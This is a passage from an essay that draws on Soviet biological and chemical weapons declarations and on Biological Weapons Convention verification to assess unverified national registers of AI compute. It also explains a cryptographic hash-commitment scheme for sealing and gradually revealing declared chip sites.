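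Moscow also suffered very little from being exposed. Western governments raised Pasechnik's evidence privately, and after 1992 they helped pay former weapons scientists to do civilian work. The Pentagon says thousands took part, with the Russian government's full approval. The payments were a sensible way to keep the scientists from selling their skills, but they would not have deterred another government from lying.

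According to Zilinskas, senior officials went back to claiming that the Soviet program had been purely defensive after Vladimir Putin became president. This contradicts their own government's statements of 1992, which makes the denial much less believable. But the program's most important facilities were still closed to outsiders when FAS published *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

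The convention still has no formal verification. By August 2026, its members had agreed on about 90 percent of a draft report on strengthening it, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but the United States was questioning language on legally binding verification. Their working group meets again on December 7.

### Fifty thousand tons

The Soviet government did not admit that its forces had chemical weapons until 1987. On December 26 of that year, the Foreign Ministry announced that the stockpile did not exceed 50,000 tons of poisonous agent, all on Soviet territory (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*). Western governments didn't believe the figure. A year later, a British minister told Parliament that Britain had pressed the Soviet government for details and received none (Hansard, 1988). In 1990 Britain still put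 the stockpile at several times the declared figure (Hansard, 1990).

| Source | Tonnes of agent |
|---|---|
| American estimates, 1960s to mid-1980s | about 400,000 |
| British estimates, same period | about 300,000 |
| Soviet statement, 1987 | at most 50,000 |
| Russia's declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 39,967 |

The Western estimates in the table come from *A History of the Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons Program* (Leitenberg, 2019). The two Moscow figures are comparable because both exclude the weight of the munitions, as SIPRI's *Celebrating a milestone* (2017) confirms for the later one. By September 2017 inspectors had verified the destruction of all 39,967 tonnes (OPCW, 2017).

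On its face, then, an unverified statement was much closer to the truth than the intelligence estimates of the countries that doubted it. But according to Leitenberg, Gorbachev reportedly ordered the military in 1987 to bury chemical weapons or dump them in the Black Sea, to bring the stockpile down to roughly the size of the American one. One Russian source claims that the original stockpile was ten times what Russia declared. If so, Moscow made the figure true by getting rid of the excess weapons. Nobody has been able to establish whether this happened.

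Other parts of the Soviet account were less accurate. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had deployed some chemical munitions in allied countries, although the 1987 statement denied it. Soviet chemists were also developing a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, and in 1986 the government built a pilot plant for them in Uzbekistan. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the work in 1991 and 1992. Russia still left the Novichoks out of its declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and told the United States in private talks in 1994 that the work had been legitimate.

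The statement still helped bring about a 1989 agreement between the two countries to exchange data on their stockpiles and inspect each other's sites. They carried it out only in part, and by 1994 American officials had serious questions about the Russian data, but the officials could at least ask about specific figures.

Honest declarations can also be disbelieved. The United States sincerely renounced biological weapons in November 1969. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), a double agent under American control kept telling Moscow that a secret American program continued, until officials in Washington found out and stopped the messages in 1971. Those messages gave any Soviet analyst who read them good reason to doubt the true declaration. A government declaring its AI compute would likewise need to keep its own deception operations from undermining the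 declaration.

### Time and respectability

Critics of unverified declarations can point to the Soviet returns, which let the government appear to comply with the Biological Weapons Convention while its laboratories made weapons. Declarations can also take the place of inspections, and some members of the convention regard voluntary transparency as a distraction from negotiating real verification. The harm could be greater in an AI agreement. If either the United States or China halted its large training runs because it believed the other's false register, the country that lied would gain a lead in AI as well as a reputation for compliance.

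But the Soviet Union would have gained just as much time by declaring nothing, since its secret program was already about 15 years old when it filed its first return. Weak verification systems can also lead to strong ones. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all had weaker predecessors, and that Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

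Both arguments are right about different uses of a declaration. Exchanging unchecked lists does little harm if nobody gives up anything important in return. A state that limits its own training because of a list it can't check takes the risk the critics describe. The first exchanges should therefore not be tied to limits on training, and the parties should keep the lists to compare with later evidence.

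### Sealing the list

A government may refuse to exchange declarations, even unchecked ones, if it fears giving its rivals a target list. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a scheme for North Korea that addresses this fear. The state commits to a complete list at the start but reveals the entries one at a time as negotiations progress.

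The method uses a cryptographic hash, the same kind of short code, or fingerprint, that could seal a company's plans for a new data center. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same code. For a chip register with four sites, it would work like this:

1. The state writes one entry per site, with its address and chips, and adds a long random number to each. Without the random number, a rival could hash likely entries, such as "20,000 H100s" at a known address, until one matched.
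2. It hashes each entry, which gives codes 1 to 4.
3. It hashes codes 1 and 2 together, and codes 3 and 4 together.
4. It hashes those two results together and publishes the final code.

To reveal its entry for site 4, the state hands over the entry with its random number, code 3, and the combined code for sites 1 and 2. Anyone can then repeat the calculation without seeing the entries for sites 1 to 3. If the result matches the published code, the entry was on the original list. The codes won't match if the state has changed the entry by even one chip.

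Philippe and colleagues also hide the number of sites. They lay a grid over North Korea with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, and give each of the 151,200 points an entry that either describes a site or records that there is none. A rival that suspects there is a site at some point can ask the state to open the entry for it. With the same spacing, the mainland United States would need about 5 million entries, but opening one would take only 23 extra codes, less than a kilobyte of data.

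A chip register could have a second set of entries, one for every AI chip that manufacturers have sold. If a serial number turned up in a smuggler's records, the state would have to open the entry for that chip and show where it had declared the chip or that it had not declared it. Each entry could also have layers, so that the state could reveal a site's existence first, its chip count before an inspection, and its tenants only in a dispute. With each 90-day update, the state would sign a new code that incorporated the previous one, so it could correct an old figure but not secretly.

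Two newer proposals would add to this. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using public random numbers to choose which missile silos a state must show to be empty. The same method could choose which chip entries to open, so the state couldn't pick the sites with the best records. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, use proofs that confirm a fact about sealed data without revealing the data. With such a proof, a state could show that its sealed entries add up to 1.7 million chips before opening any of them.

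The seal can weaken with age. Researchers have found two different documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older hash function. A state that could produce two lists with the same code could choose later which to reveal. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions, so that the seal holds as long as one of them remains secure. Each side could contribute one that it trusts.

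### What the seal leaves out

No seal can show that the list was complete. If a state has 1.75 million chips and seals a list of 1.7 million, every entry it opens can be accurate and still omit the other 50,000. If a rival asks about the site where those chips are hidden, the state will open an entry recording that there is nothing there. It can't take that answer back, but someone still has to enter the building to prove it false. Philippe and colleagues therefore pair the scheme with special inspections of places that the list leaves out.

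Sealing also reduces the chance of exposure, which the whole argument depends on. An engineer at an undeclared data center could see that its address was missing from a published register, but could not check a sealed one and so would not know there was anything to report. The verification body could accept confidential tips about any address and then ask the state for the entry. The state would infer from a single request that someone suspected that address, so the body should send it in a batch with several hundred others chosen at random.
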